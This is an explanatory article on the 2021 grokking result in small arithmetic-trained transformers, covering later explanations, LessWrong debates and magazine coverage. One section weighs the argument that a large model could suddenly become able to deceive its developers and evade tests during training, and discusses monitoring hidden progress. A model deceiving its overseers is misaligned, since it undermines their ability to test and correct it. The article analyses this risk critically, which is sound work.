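# How the grokking result was popularized on Twitter, LessWrong and in science journalism

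## What the 2021 paper found and what its training curve shows

In machine learning, grokking is when a neural network memorizes its training examples but fails on others, then gets those right too after much more training. Researchers at OpenAI reported it in 2021 in small networks learning arithmetic tables, and took the name from a verb in a Robert Heinlein novel. People discussed the result on Twitter, YouTube and the forum LessWrong, and magazines covered it. The word has since drifted towards meaning any sudden gain in understanding, in a machine or a person. The original finding is much narrower, and its best-known graph is easy to misread.

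### Training, memorizing and generalizing

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. To train one, researchers feed it examples with known answers, called the training data, and compute how far off its outputs are, called the loss. An algorithm called an optimizer then shifts the weights slightly to lower the loss. Each shift is an optimization step, and a training run can take thousands or millions of them.

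A network with enough weights can store its training data, so a high score on that data is weak evidence that it has found the rule behind the examples. Researchers therefore keep some examples, called held-out or validation data, out of training and use them only as a test. A network generalizes if it gives right answers on new examples, and has overfitted if it does well on its training data but badly on held-out data. Google's *Overfitting*, a page of the company's introductory course, compares an overfitted model to an invention that works only in the laboratory. It also teaches the usual diagnosis, which is to plot the loss on both sets against the number of steps and suspect overfitting if the validation curve turns upward while the training curve keeps falling or levels off.

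Many practitioners stop training around then. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that grokking attracted attention partly because it suggests that stopping early can mean missing a better solution.

Weight decay is a common form of regularization, the general term for measures against overfitting. At every training step, the optimizer also shrinks each weight a little, so weights stay large only where they lower the loss enough to offset the shrinking. This favours simpler solutions.

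The experiment uses modular arithmetic, in which the numbers run in a cycle, as on a clock face, where eight hours after seven o'clock is three o'clock. Arithmetic mod 97 uses the numbers 0 to 96 and then starts again at 0. Division works in this system too. For example, 3 divided by 5 is 20, because 5 times 20 is 100, which is 3 more than 97. Since 97 is prime, every division by a number other than zero has exactly one answer.

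### The experiment

Alethea Power, Yuri Burda, Harri Edwards and Igor Babuschkin of OpenAI, with Vedant Misra, who had since moved to Google, presented the work at a 2021 workshop of the ICLR machine-learning conference. They posted the paper, *Grokking*, as a preprint on 6 January 2022.

Their data were tables of equations of the form a ∘ b = c, where ∘ is an operation on two inputs. They tried addition, subtraction, division and several polynomials mod 97, as well as ways of combining permutations of five objects, which form the group S5. For each run, they trained the network on a random fraction of a table's equations and held out the rest. The network had to fill in the missing entries, a task the paper compares to solving a Sudoku.

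The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol. Nothing in the input indicated that 6 comes after 5, or that the symbols were numbers at all, so the network could learn any structure only from the equations. Zero aside, division mod 97 is therefore the same puzzle as subtraction mod 96 with the symbols renamed, and Power and colleagues did find that subtraction and division needed about the same amount of data.

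The network was a tiny version of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It had two layers and about 400,000 parameters (weights), not counting those that encode the symbols. One graphics processor is enough to repeat the experiments quickly.

### One run on two axes

The paper's first figure covers a single task, division mod 97. The full table has 9,312 equations (97 numbers to divide, 96 to divide by), and half of them were used for training. Two curves show accuracy on the training half and on the held-out half. The horizontal axis counts optimization steps on a logarithmic scale, so the distance from 1,000 to 10,000 is the same as from 100,000 to 1,000,000.

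Training accuracy is close to perfect before step 1,000. The network has about 86 weights for every training equation, so it can easily memorize them. In a separate test, Power and colleagues scrambled the answers of up to 3,000 training equations, and the networks still reached 100% accuracy on the training data, including the wrong answers, in about the same time.

Held-out accuracy is near chance, about one right answer in 97, at step 1,000 and stays there until roughly step 100,000. Held-out loss rises from about step 100 onwards. It rises while accuracy stays flat because the network is putting more probability on wrong answers, which increases the loss without changing the number of right answers. By the usual diagnosis, the network is badly overfitted, and most people would have stopped the run. Around step 100,000, the held-out loss starts to fall and accuracy starts to climb, coming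 close to perfect near step 1,000,000.

In the text, Power and colleagues put the delay at 1,000 times the number of steps that memorization took. The round numbers in the caption show only that the factor was at least about 100, since they place memorization somewhere before step 1,000. Either way, the delay is far longer than in ordinary training, where the two curves usually rise more or less together.

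The final climb in the held-out curve takes up about 90% of the million training steps shown, but it looks like a jump because the step axis is not linear. Memorization is over within the first 1,000 steps, and the held-out curve then stays flat until about step 100,000.

| Stage of the run | Steps | Share of a linear axis | Share of a logarithmic axis from 1 to 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizing the training half | up to 1,000 | 0.1% at most | 50% |
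| Held-out accuracy near chance | 1,000 to 100,000 | about 10% | 33% |
| Held-out accuracy climbing | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | about 90% | 17% |

Alignment researcher Quintin Pope made this point in a 2023 review of grokking papers. He measured the published graph and estimated that the climb took about 80% to 95% of all the steps, depending on where one marks its start and end. The famous graph of a sudden leap therefore shows a run that spent most of its time generalizing. Memorization would be invisible without the logarithmic axis, which accurately shows the ratio between the two times but makes the climb look far steeper than it was.

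Grokking can also be fast. Pope added that this mostly happens when researchers use an explicit regularizer such as weight decay, and the run in the figure had none.

### Why this run was so slow

According to the appendix, Power and colleagues used weight decay and a budget of 100,000 steps for most experiments. For the run in the figure, they turned weight decay off and allowed 1,000,000 steps, "for emphasizing how late into the optimization process the generalization can begin". Magazines later reported that the discovery began with a run accidentally left going too long, but the researchers made the published run long on purpose. Under the paper's normal settings, any network that generalized had done so by the step at which the network in the figure began to generalize.

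Later experiments indicate how much weight decay matters. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) trained networks on modular addition and multiplication together, with half the data held out, and varied only the strength of weight decay. At the strongest setting, held-out accuracy reached 90% after about 13,000 steps. At a tenth of that strength it took about 98,000 steps, and with no weight decay the networks did not reach 90% before training ended. These figures don't show how steeply accuracy rose. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues also found that networks took longer to grok with weaker decay, and that they did not grok without some form of regularization.

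That makes the original figure puzzling, because it is unclear why a network that has already memorized its training data would later generalize if nothing shrinks its weights. Thilak, Littwin and colleagues at Apple looked for an explanation in *The Slingshot Mechanism* (2022) by repeating the setup, again without weight decay. Training accuracy was high by about step 300, but held-out accuracy improved only after step 100,000. Late in the run, they noticed a repeating cycle in which the weights of the last layer grew quickly, the training loss spiked, and the growth levelled off. Bumps in held-out accuracy tended to come with the spikes. When they raised a small constant that limits the optimizer's step size, the spikes disappeared and the network did not generalize, even after 500,000 steps.

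In *Grokking or Glitching?*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) traced the spikes to rounding in the computer's arithmetic. A network that already gets every training example right can still lower its loss by raising the right answer's score further above the others. Once that gap passes about 16, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the correction signal for the right answer to zero, while tiny signals for the wrong answers remain. This imbalance makes the weights drift and grow, and the optimizer, Adam, enlarges its steps because the signals are so small. When the gap shrinks again for a few examples, their signal returns at full size, and the loss jumps because the resulting update is some 40 to 50 times larger than the one before. Computing the loss in 64-bit arithmetic was enough to remove the spikes.

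In their own division run, held-out accuracy rose in jumps, one per spike, and reached 100% after 500,000 training steps. A climb that looks gradual over the whole run may therefore consist of many small jumps.

Rounding can also have the opposite effect. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found that it can stop learning altogether, and on small datasets it did so before held-out accuracy had moved at all. When they replaced the part of the calculation that suffers from rounding with a more stable version, the networks grokked without weight decay. One possible explanation for both groups' results is that rounding stalls the network and the spikes later get it learning again. Both groups ran their own experiments, so neither result establishes what happened in the 2021 run. Still, the slow climb in the figure probably owes a good deal to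 the optimizer and the number format, and would probably look different on another setup with the same table.

### How much the delay depends on the data

Dataset size matters at least as much as weight decay. Power and colleagues report that long delays are typical only when the training set is close to the smallest one from which the network could generalize within its training budget. With more data, the training and held-out curves track each other more closely, as in most machine learning.

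Near the lower limit, the waiting time rises steeply. For the S5 table, with 25% to 30% of the equations in training, removing 1% of the data added 40% to 50% to the median number of steps before held-out accuracy reached 99%. Five such cuts in a row would multiply the wait by between five and eight. The time needed to memorize the training data hardly changed, and if anything fell, since there was less to memorize. Most of the gap between the two curves therefore depends on how much of the table the experimenter holds out.

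The delay also depends on how the numbers are written. Prieto and colleagues replaced the separate symbol for each number with a random string of 14 binary digits, which made the examples harder to memorize. Training and held-out accuracy on modular addition then rose together. This suggests that the delay depends more on how easy the examples are to memorize than on anything special about modular arithmetic.

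The network never generalized on some tables within the training budget. One was x³ + xy² + y mod 97, where it memorized the training equations but did not generalize even when they made up 95% of the table. Operations that give the same result when the inputs are swapped, such as addition, tended to need less data than similar ones that do not. Continued training therefore does not guarantee generalization, which also depends on the operation, the share of the table used for training and the settings.

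### What the paper claimed

Power and colleagues made these claims:

- Small networks can fill in the missing entries of many kinds of operation table, and sometimes begin to do so long after memorizing the training data.
- The less data there is, the more training this takes. Weight decay helps most, and more than halved the data needed compared with most of the alternatives they tried.
- Networks that generalize sometimes arrange their symbols in a way that mirrors the mathematics. After training on modular addition, for instance, the numbers can lie around a circle.
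- Such tables are a cheap and convenient place to test theories of generalization.

They did not claim the following:

- That large models grok. They trained only the small transformer, and left open whether extra training could make up for missing data on other kinds of dataset. Jeffares and van der Schaar judged in 2025 that grokking was not a practical concern in training frontier models.
- That they knew the cause. They conjectured that noise in training pushes the network towards solutions that small changes to the weights barely disturb. On S5, networks with such solutions did tend to score better on held-out data, but the authors called that investigation preliminary.
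- That the network understands arithmetic. Their evidence is accuracy on the held-out part of the same table, along with some pictures of how the network arranges its symbols. "Grokking" was their name for the late rise in that accuracy.

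## How Twitter, YouTube and LessWrong took up the result

Only some of the people who first explained the paper online described its experimental conditions. Yannic Kilcher, who reviews machine-learning papers on YouTube, made a video that follows the paper closely. Class Central's list of its chapters includes the operation tables, the quantities that influence grokking, weight decay and the appendix. One chapter relates grokking to double descent, in which a network's test error falls, rises and falls again as researchers add parameters. Chris Endemann (2024) was still recommending the video on a data-science teaching page at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Endemann's introduction describes a model "achieving a deep and intuitive understanding" but doesn't mention that the model was a tiny network trained on arithmetic.

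More explanations followed the preprint of January 2022. Aleksa Gordić, a machine-learning engineer, posted a Twitter thread that month which included the story of a training run someone forgot to stop. On 11 January the researcher Beren Millidge published a blog post that reproduces the famous graph but mentions neither arithmetic nor the size of the network. It treats grokking as a general property of networks that have more weights than they need to fit their data. Millidge speculated that many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly, and that noise in training makes the network drift among them at random until it reaches one that generalizes. Weight decay would shorten the search by keeping the drift close to small weights.

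deeplearning.ai's newsletter was more careful about scale. Its item *Learning After Overfitting* gave the size of the models and the roughly 10,000 examples per equation, and warned that the discovery came from a "petri dish" and still needed testing on "life-size models and datasets". But it left out weight decay, and it garbled the paper's result about data. The newsletter reported about 45% more steps for a training set 30% as large, whereas in the paper, cutting just 1% of the data could have that effect. This makes the delay look far less sensitive to data than it is.

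### The first arguments on LessWrong

LessWrong is a forum where many users worry about the risks of advanced AI, and its readers wanted to know what grokking implied about neural networks in general. In *Hypothesis*, posted on 8 February 2022, Quintin Pope argued that training should gradually replace memorized answers with general rules in all networks, and that grokking would be an unusually clear case of this. His argument concerned circuits, which are parts of a network that each carry out one piece of the computation. He reasoned that a circuit that memorizes one example is reinforced only by that example, while a general circuit is reinforced by every example it handles.

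The alignment researcher Rohin Shah disagreed in the comments. Most systems, including language models, don't seem to grok, so Shah wanted an explanation that would not apply to them. Shah suggested that arithmetic tables may be special because there are only two solutions, memorizing the table or finding the true rule, with nothing useful in between. Shah also predicted that once grokking had begun, much larger optimization steps would speed it up.

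Another commenter, Tom Lieberum, tried this and found that steps five or ten times larger helped on modular addition, but larger steps never helped on the S5 table. On modular division, a fivefold increase worked well from the start of training but destroyed the progress when Lieberum introduced it midway. Shah dropped the prediction, though the experiments didn't establish Pope's account either. Two weeks after posting the account, Pope recommended it in the thread *Favorite / most obscure research on understanding DNNs?* (2022) as a personal favourite that might not be correct.

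### How the network adds

Lieberum then took part in the early stages of a project by Neel Nanda, who had recently left the AI company Anthropic. Their write-up, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, appeared on 15 August 2022. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights what computation it performs. Nanda trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers mod 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and then reverse engineered the trained network.

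The method is easiest to picture with the numbers 0 to 112 spaced evenly around a circle, so that adding a number means rotating by an angle. To add a and b, the network does the following:

1. It converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb). Here w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k, called the frequency. This step is easy, because the network can simply store the values for each of the 113 symbols.
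2. It multiplies these values together and combines the products with the standard trigonometric identities. For example, cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. It scores every possible answer c by cos(w(a+b−c)). A cosine is at its highest, 1, after a whole number of turns, which happens exactly when a+b−c is a multiple of 113.

In addition modulo 113, 100 + 50 is 37. With a single frequency, the best wrong answer scores about 0.998, barely below the right answer's score of 1. The network therefore ran the calculation at five frequencies and added the scores. All five waves peak together only at the right answer. The frequencies vary from one training run to the next.

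Nanda had several kinds of evidence for this. Groups of neurons responded to particular frequencies, and the formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Replacing the real outputs with the formula's also lowered the loss, so the part the formula left out was, on balance, making the network's predictions worse.

### Excluded loss

Once Nanda knew the network's method, he could look for it earlier in training. He deleted the cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) components from the network's outputs and measured the loss on the training data, which he called excluded loss. The deletion should hardly affect a network that has only memorized the table, because it removes just 2 of 12,769 directions, but it makes a network that relies on the waves perform much worse.

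The network memorized its training data in about 1,000 passes. From then until pass 9,000, ordinary training loss hardly moved, but excluded loss steadily diverged from it. The network was relying increasingly on the general method for its training performance, while its held-out performance was still terrible because the memorized answers interfered. Held-out loss fell only between about pass 9,000 and pass 13,000, as weight decay removed what remained of the memorization. The steady progress before that fall is strong evidence against Millidge's random drift, at least for this network, since a random search would not progress steadily.

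A companion measure, trig loss, changed less smoothly. Nanda calculated it by keeping only the wave components and deleting everything else, which shows how well the general method works alone. Trig loss improved rapidly between about passes 8,000 and 12,000. So the general solution had been building up for thousands of passes, but it became good at the task fairly quickly.

### Phase changes, regularization and limited data

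Nanda summed up the conditions for grokking as phase changes, regularization and limited data. A phase change is a rapid improvement in one ability during training, with or without earlier memorization. With plentiful data, he found one in each of four small tasks: modular addition, five-digit addition, spotting repeated sequences and finding the largest number in a list. When he cut the data and added weight decay, the models grokked on all four tasks.

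As in the 2021 experiments, the delay appears when there is barely enough data to generalize. With that amount of data, weight decay only slightly favours the general solution, and memorization is still quicker to reach. For five-digit addition, Nanda found by trial and error that the amount was about 700 examples, out of billions of possible sums. This extended the original result, in which networks had typically trained on a substantial share of a small table.

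The post is explicit about how much confidence each claim deserves:

| Claim | Nanda's own assessment |
|---|---|
| The network adds using waves and trigonometric identities | Confident |
| The small tasks show phase changes, and grok with less data and weight decay | Confident |
| Phase changes occur because several parts of a circuit are useful only together | Speculative |
| The smooth loss curves of large models are sums of many small phase changes | Speculative |
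| Dangerous abilities may therefore emerge suddenly | Highly speculative |

He also said that he had reduced his confusion about grokking to his confusion about phase changes, and did not claim to understand either fully. Some readers went further, including the blogger dmm, who covered the work in October 2022 under the heading *Grokking is (more or less) solved*.

Nanda later counted about 1,000 likes and 300,000 views for the work on Twitter. He thought this did much more to make people aware of it than publishing the paper version, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, at a leading conference. Peer review improved the writing and experiments, but some of the more interesting speculation was moved to an appendix. The YouTube channel Welch Labs later covered the result in a half-hour video, *The most complex model we actually understand* (2025). One chapter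 is about the "accidental discovery" at OpenAI, but much of the video explains the trigonometry in the analysis, and it ends with excluded loss and newer work on a commercial language model.

### The argument about dangerous abilities

The last row of the table is the reason many LessWrong readers cared. As an argument, it runs roughly like this:

1. Abilities can appear abruptly while a small network trains.
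2. Large models go through phase changes too.
3. So a dangerous ability, such as deceiving its developers, could appear in a large model without warning.

If this is right, regular testing during training is less reassuring than it seems. Tests would catch a model that at first tried to deceive people and did it badly, but they could miss one that went quickly from not trying to deceiving people well. Nanda acknowledged that this was reasoning after the fact. He had done the project because he was on holiday and got hooked on the puzzle.

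Premise 1 is true of held-out accuracy, but it depends partly on what is measured. Jeffares and van der Schaar point to work showing that the effect is much less striking on ordinary plots of loss. Excluded loss even revealed progress thousands of passes before accuracy changed. An optimist could reply to the whole argument that abilities only seem to appear without warning, and that better measurements would detect them earlier.

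That reply works best in hindsight, because Nanda could compute excluded loss only after he had reverse engineered the finished network and learned which frequencies to delete. Nobody has a comparable formula for deception, and Nanda says that people underestimate how much harder even a one-layer language model is to interpret.

The best evidence for premise 2 comes from induction heads, not grokking. Induction heads are parts of a transformer that find an earlier appearance of the current piece of text and predict that whatever followed it then will follow again. If "Dursley" appeared earlier in a story, they help the model complete the name after "D". Anthropic researchers found that induction heads form within a narrow window of training, in models of up to 13 billion parameters, and that the models' ability to use earlier text improves sharply at the same time. Unlike in grokking, no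 long period of memorization comes first. The writer Gwern nonetheless keeps a reading list on grokking in a folder for "emergence" within "scaling", and this sort of grouping makes it easy to treat delayed and ordinary jumps as the same thing.

Besides these two premises, the conclusion requires that a dangerous ability depend on one circuit, or on a few that form at about the same time. An ability that depended on many circuits forming at different times would grow gradually, even if each circuit formed suddenly. This happened on a small scale in Nanda's five-digit addition, where each digit of the answer had its own phase change and together they made a bumpy but fairly continuous curve. Nanda raised this objection himself, and the grokking experiments don't resolve it.

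### Turning grokking on and off

In October 2022, *Omnigrok*, by Liu, Michaud and Tegmark at MIT, showed that the delay could be switched on and off. The paper plotted loss against the weight norm, which measures the overall size of a network's weights. Training loss is L-shaped, high when the weights are too small and then flat and close to zero. Test loss is U-shaped, with its lowest point at a medium weight norm. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its training data almost at once and still be far from the region where it would generalize. Weight decay then has to shrink the weights into that region.

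This gives a simple estimate of the delay. Under weight decay of strength γ, the norm shrinks roughly as w₀e^(−γt), so it takes about ln(w₀/w_c)/γ steps to fall from w₀ to the right size, w_c. Halving the weight decay therefore doubles the delay. In a toy experiment, the time to reach 95% test accuracy varied in this way, while the time to reach 95% training accuracy did not depend on weight decay.

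"Omnigrok: Grokking Beyond Algorithmic Data" induced grokking on ordinary tasks. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the experiment used only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images and larger starting weights. The network quickly fitted the training images, and test accuracy improved much later. On film reviews, with starting weights six times the usual size, the network had overfitted within 100 steps and began to generalize at around 1,000, though without a sharp jump. A network predicting a property of molecules also showed a delay. None of these networks grokked with normal starting weights. Holding the weight norm at a small fixed value almost eliminated the delay in modular addition.

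The experiments show that grokking is hard to produce outside arithmetic, although the title suggests it is everywhere. Michaud wrote on LessWrong that he would be "pretty surprised" if the trick for speeding up arithmetic had much relevance to training large language models. He thought the work could contribute to safety more indirectly, by helping people understand why new abilities appear and so anticipate them.

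*Omnigrok* was one of the papers that changed Pope's mind about grokking. In July 2023 he wrote that he had been "way too excited" about the original result and now thought grokking was "probably a not-particularly-important optimization artifact". It seemed to him to come from training setups that were bad enough for the network to memorize first, but had just enough regularization to correct the mistake later. The developers of a very capable system would presumably tune their setup better, so he saw little reason to expect lessons from grokking to carry over.

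One of Pope's supporting experiments was weaker than it sounded. He said that he could "fully avoid grokking" by removing nearly all sources of regularization. Michaud asked whether this meant that the network generalized without a delay or that it never generalized. The network did not generalize within 30,000 steps. This shows that regularization matters but not that a good setup removes the delay, for which *Omnigrok* is better evidence.

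Later work on optimizers also supports him. Prieto and colleagues built an optimizer that removes the part of each update that lowers the loss only by scaling up the network's existing outputs. Their networks generalized quickly, without the initial overfitting. Tveit, Remseth and Skogvold (2025), in *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking*, found that replacing the common optimizer AdamW with the newer Muon made grokking start significantly sooner across seven mostly arithmetic tasks.

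Nanda had found phase changes in networks with plenty of data and no delay, so they can't be explained away by calling the delay an artifact. Pope accepted that phase changes were a broader phenomenon, and thought they were better studied in induction heads and other realistic cases.

Nanda came to a similar view of his own work. In a later self-review, he was proud of showing that researchers can reverse engineer a trained network, but wrote of the work that "people often overrate it". He thought it could be misleading to treat grokking as a key insight into how language models learn, because grokking is fragile and requires the right settings and a lot of repeated training on the same data.

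### Do language models grok?

Language models usually see most of their training text only about once, so they have little chance to memorize a fixed set of examples and then keep training on it. Nanda gave this as the reason grokking was probably not relevant to large models in a 2022 post.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, tested whether grokking occurs in OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They used ten snapshots from its pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. For each snapshot, they measured the loss on samples of the training text and the scores on benchmarks in mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge. They report that grokking occurs only locally, with the model memorizing different groups of text at different times and improving on related test questions after a lag. The lag was longer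 for harder material. They say that the classic form, in which a network memorizes most of its data together and later improves on most test questions together, "cannot be found in LLM pretraining".

There are reasons to doubt that the local version is the same phenomenon. Li and colleagues count a piece of text as memorized when its loss becomes low and stays there, which can happen before the model has trained on it. They acknowledge that earlier studies might have called this generalization. They also focus on test questions that the model ended up answering consistently, and group them by when that began. This sorting guarantees that each group's score rises sharply at some point, so the only real evidence of grokking is the lag between learning to predict text and answering questions about it. That lag is interesting, but it is much weaker evidence than near-perfect training accuracy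 alongside chance-level test accuracy on the same task.

Their more useful contribution to the safety argument may be a way to monitor hidden progress. OLMoE sends each input through a selection of specialized subnetworks, called experts. As training went on, related inputs increasingly took similar routes, even after the loss had levelled off, and this similarity tracked benchmark performance. Unlike excluded loss, this measure can be used without knowing the algorithm in advance. But it reflects general improvement and would not identify a particular dangerous ability.

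A smaller test found no grokking. *Too Big to Think* (2025) trained a transformer with 10.6 million parameters on addition and subtraction for 1.5 million iterations. It reached about 98% on problems like those in its training data but stayed at 0% on the kind held out from training. This was one preliminary run, so it mainly shows that long training does not always produce grokking. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) treats the effect of model size as a competition between the time a model needs to memorize and the time it needs to generalize.

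In a 2025 position paper, Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that grokking is an edge case. They write that attempts to find its standard form in realistic settings had failed, and that examples outside arithmetic generally relied on greatly enlarged starting weights. Research interest was still high, with 149 main-track papers at NeurIPS 2024 mentioning grokking, double descent or the lottery ticket hypothesis. Jeffares and van der Schaar want researchers to keep studying these topics, but to use them to test general theories of learning instead of explaining each one as a separate puzzle. Their examples of useful results from grokking include Nanda's progress measures.

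On this evidence, grokking now adds little to the case that dangerous abilities could appear without warning. The delay before generalization depends heavily on the training setup, and nobody has shown grokking in the strict sense during the pretraining of a large language model. Phase changes that do occur in large models, such as the formation of induction heads, are stronger evidence. It is unclear whether an ability as complex as deception would appear in the same way, or whether anyone would know what to measure beforehand.

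## How magazines told the story

Between August 2023 and the summer of 2024, a team at Google and three magazines explained grokking to a wider audience. The Google article focused on the conditions that produce the delay. The magazines added interviews and an appealing story about a network that learned arithmetic because someone forgot to stop its training run. They also tended to present the result as a clue to how large language models work, although the 2021 experiments involved only a tiny network.

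### Google's interactive article

*Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) lets readers move along a training curve and watch a network's weights change. Besides modular addition, it uses an easier task to show why generalization is delayed. Each example is a string of 30 ones and zeros, and the network has to predict whether the first three digits contain an odd number of ones. The other 27 digits are irrelevant, so readers can see from the weights whether the network has learned the right rule.

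The network first memorized its 1,200 training strings, using all thirty digits, and did no better than guessing on new strings. Weight decay then shrank the weights attached to the distracting digits. Training loss rose slightly before the network generalized, because shrinking the weights made the fit to the training strings slightly worse. Test loss dropped sharply when the last of those weights disappeared, but most weights had moved smoothly from one solution to the other.

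The article's main caution is that grokking is "a contingent phenomenon". Pearce and colleagues trained more than a thousand networks on the ones-and-zeros task, nine for each combination of settings. With too little weight decay, the network only memorized. Somewhat more produced grokking. With more still, training and test loss fell together with no delay, and with too much, the network learned nothing. Modular addition was more sensitive to the setup. Their simplest network did not generalize, even with weight decay, until they split at least one of its weight matrices into a product of two. Another network, trained without weight decay, began to generalize and then switched to memorizing.

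Pearce and colleagues open the article by asking whether large language models generalize or just repeat memorized text, but they don't claim that their small networks answer this. They say it isn't yet clear how to apply their methods to the largest models, and mention only as a possibility that such models grok many things at different speeds. *Grokking in machine learning*, on the news site The Decoder, was less cautious. It kept the phrase "contingent phenomenon" but reported that grokking "can also occur in larger models" and that researchers can sometimes predict it reliably. Pearce and colleagues had written only of "promising results" in prediction, and some of the methods they meant require knowing the general solution beforehand.

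### What the magazines explained

MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why*, published on 4 March 2024, begins with grokking but is mainly about how little anyone understands large models. Hattie Zhou, a researcher at the University of Montreal and Apple, wondered whether anyone can be confident that a model has stopped learning, since it may need more training. The 2021 experiments don't answer that question, because a network that had failed by the end of training might have succeeded later. Lauro Langosco of the University of Cambridge saw no consensus about the cause of grokking. That was fair, but the article leaves out Nanda's reverse engineering and the experiments with weight decay, so readers could easily conclude that nobody had explained any of it.

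Most of the article concerns double descent and whether classical statistics can explain deep learning. Langosco and colleagues had argued that grokking and double descent are aspects of one phenomenon. At the same conference, Alicia Curth, also at Cambridge, and her colleagues argued that double descent is an illusion. They said it arises because researchers measure a model's complexity by counting parameters, when an extra parameter sometimes makes a model less complex. The magazine warned that theories developed on small models may not hold for large ones, but only well after the passage on grokking.

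Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*, by Anil Ananthaswamy (2024), followed on 12 April and covers the research itself much better. It describes Nanda's trigonometric method and a second method that Ziming Liu and colleagues at MIT found in other networks, which they called the "pizza" algorithm. In this method, the numbers again lie around a circle. To add two of them, the network in effect draws an arrow from the centre to each and finds the line that bisects the angle between the arrows. Pairs with the same sum share a line, so the network can get the sum from the line. For example, on a clock face, 1 + 3 and 10 + 6 both come to 4, and both pairs give the line through 2 and 8.

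Only about 40% of the algorithms that Liu's team found were versions of the clock or the pizza, and the team could not decipher the rest. The story that researchers now know how a grokked network adds is therefore true of only some networks.

Quanta Magazine also reported on a University of Maryland experiment in which researchers mixed wrong answers into the training data. The network first memorized everything, including the errors. Power and colleagues had shown that a network can memorize false equations, but this one, once it had grokked, could also give the correct answers to the training questions the researchers had mislabeled.

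In the article, Nanda told Ananthaswamy that changes that seem sudden can be "gradual under the surface". Ananthaswamy cautioned that researchers had studied only extremely small networks, and that the findings might not hold for bigger ones. The computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, whom MIT Technology Review had also interviewed, called modular arithmetic "a drop in the ocean" compared with everything neural networks now do. He doubted that reverse engineering one solution would be enough to explain why networks generalize.

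Later work supports the idea of gradual change. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Chopra (2026) tracked the effective rank of a network's weight matrices, which is roughly the number of independent directions they use. Every transformer memorized its training data within 250 steps and reached 95% test accuracy between steps 6,500 and 21,000. Rank fell most steeply about 900 steps later. So although the general method starts to form well before test accuracy rises, some of the internal simplification happens afterwards. Forcing the matrices to have low rank did not speed up grokking, and in one version it prevented 15 of 20 runs from grokking.

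*Training Neural Networks to Grok*, a 2024 article by Sandrine Ceurstemont in *Communications of the ACM*, is mostly about whether grokking is widespread. Ahmed Imtiaz Humayun of Rice University and his colleagues looked for it in networks trained on common image collections. Nobody had seen grokking in these networks with the standard test images, so they used adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to confuse a network. They reported grokking in every such test, and also in a language model tested on altered text from Shakespeare.

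This stretches the term, because the network in the 2021 experiments at first failed on ordinary held-out examples, while Humayun's improved late at resisting deliberately difficult ones, a different ability that matters for security. Ceurstemont noted that the original result came from a specific setting and a small dataset, but the article has no warning comparable to Belkin's. Richard Baraniuk, one of Humayun's co-authors, compared the long training to the 10,000 hours of practice that people supposedly need to become experts.

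The article's other main interviewee, Irina Rish of the Université de Montréal, described a more practical use: predicting which training runs will grok. Her team found that in transformers that later grokked on arithmetic, the training loss oscillated early in training. Researchers could stop a run that shows no such oscillation and save computing time. This would partly address Zhou's worry about stopping too soon, at least for arithmetic.

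### The forgotten training run

All three magazines reported that the discovery began by accident. The best first-hand account is a talk that Power gave on 14 September 2022, transcribed by Girl Geek X (2022), an organization that runs events for women in technology. The event was a networking and recruiting evening at OpenAI for more than 120 guests, though Quanta Magazine called it a conference when quoting the talk. In the talk, *If At First You Don't Succeed, Try Try Again*, Power encouraged people without a background in AI to apply for jobs at OpenAI. The network that kept training through failure was a parallel to Power's own route into the field.

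Power said that a coworker went on vacation and forgot to stop an experiment, then came back a week later and found that the network had learned the pattern. The team then recreated the effect many times, on a variety of tasks and with two independent implementations.

The magazine versions differ from this in several details:

| Account | Who left the run going | For how long | How the team found out |
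|---|---|---|---|
| Power, in the Girl Geek X transcript | A coworker on vacation | A week | The coworker came back |
| MIT Technology Review | Burda and Edwards, with several experiments | Days instead of hours | The pair came back |
| Quanta Magazine | A team member on vacation | Not stated | Automatic testing alerted the others |
| Communications of the ACM | The team | "Much longer" than usual | Not stated |

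The story was circulating before the talk. Gordić wrote in a January 2022 Twitter thread that the authors had forgotten to turn off training. In every version, someone left training on by mistake and the network generalized during the extra time.

The accounts may differ less than they seem to. "A week" and "days" could describe the same period, and the coworker could have been Burda or Edwards, though neither account establishes this. MIT Technology Review quotes neither of them and gives no source for its version. Quanta Magazine mentions automatic testing, which is not in Power's talk, and doesn't explain where that detail came from. Still, the basic story is probably true, since a co-author told it publicly at OpenAI's own event.

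None of the accounts gives the number of training steps, which would be more useful than the number of days. It's also unclear which task the network was learning. The magazines describe addition, but Power mentioned addition, division and combining permutations without saying which was running that week.

The paper by Power and colleagues does not include the anecdote about the forgotten run. Its best-known graph comes from a run that they deliberately made long. They could still have noticed the effect by chance and then planned experiments to study it. But readers who see the anecdote next to the graph could easily mistake the graph for a record of the forgotten run.

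In February 2026, a viewer of the Welch Labs video *The most complex model we actually understand* asked on the forum Hacker News, *Who discovered grokking and why is the name hard to find?* and called the omission "a shabby way to treat someone". Another user linked to the paper, and the reply was that it has five authors and does not contain the word "vacation". Welch Labs had written in the video's description that it couldn't reach the team for comment on the origin story. The closest thing to a published answer had appeared almost two years earlier, when MIT Technology Review named two researchers.

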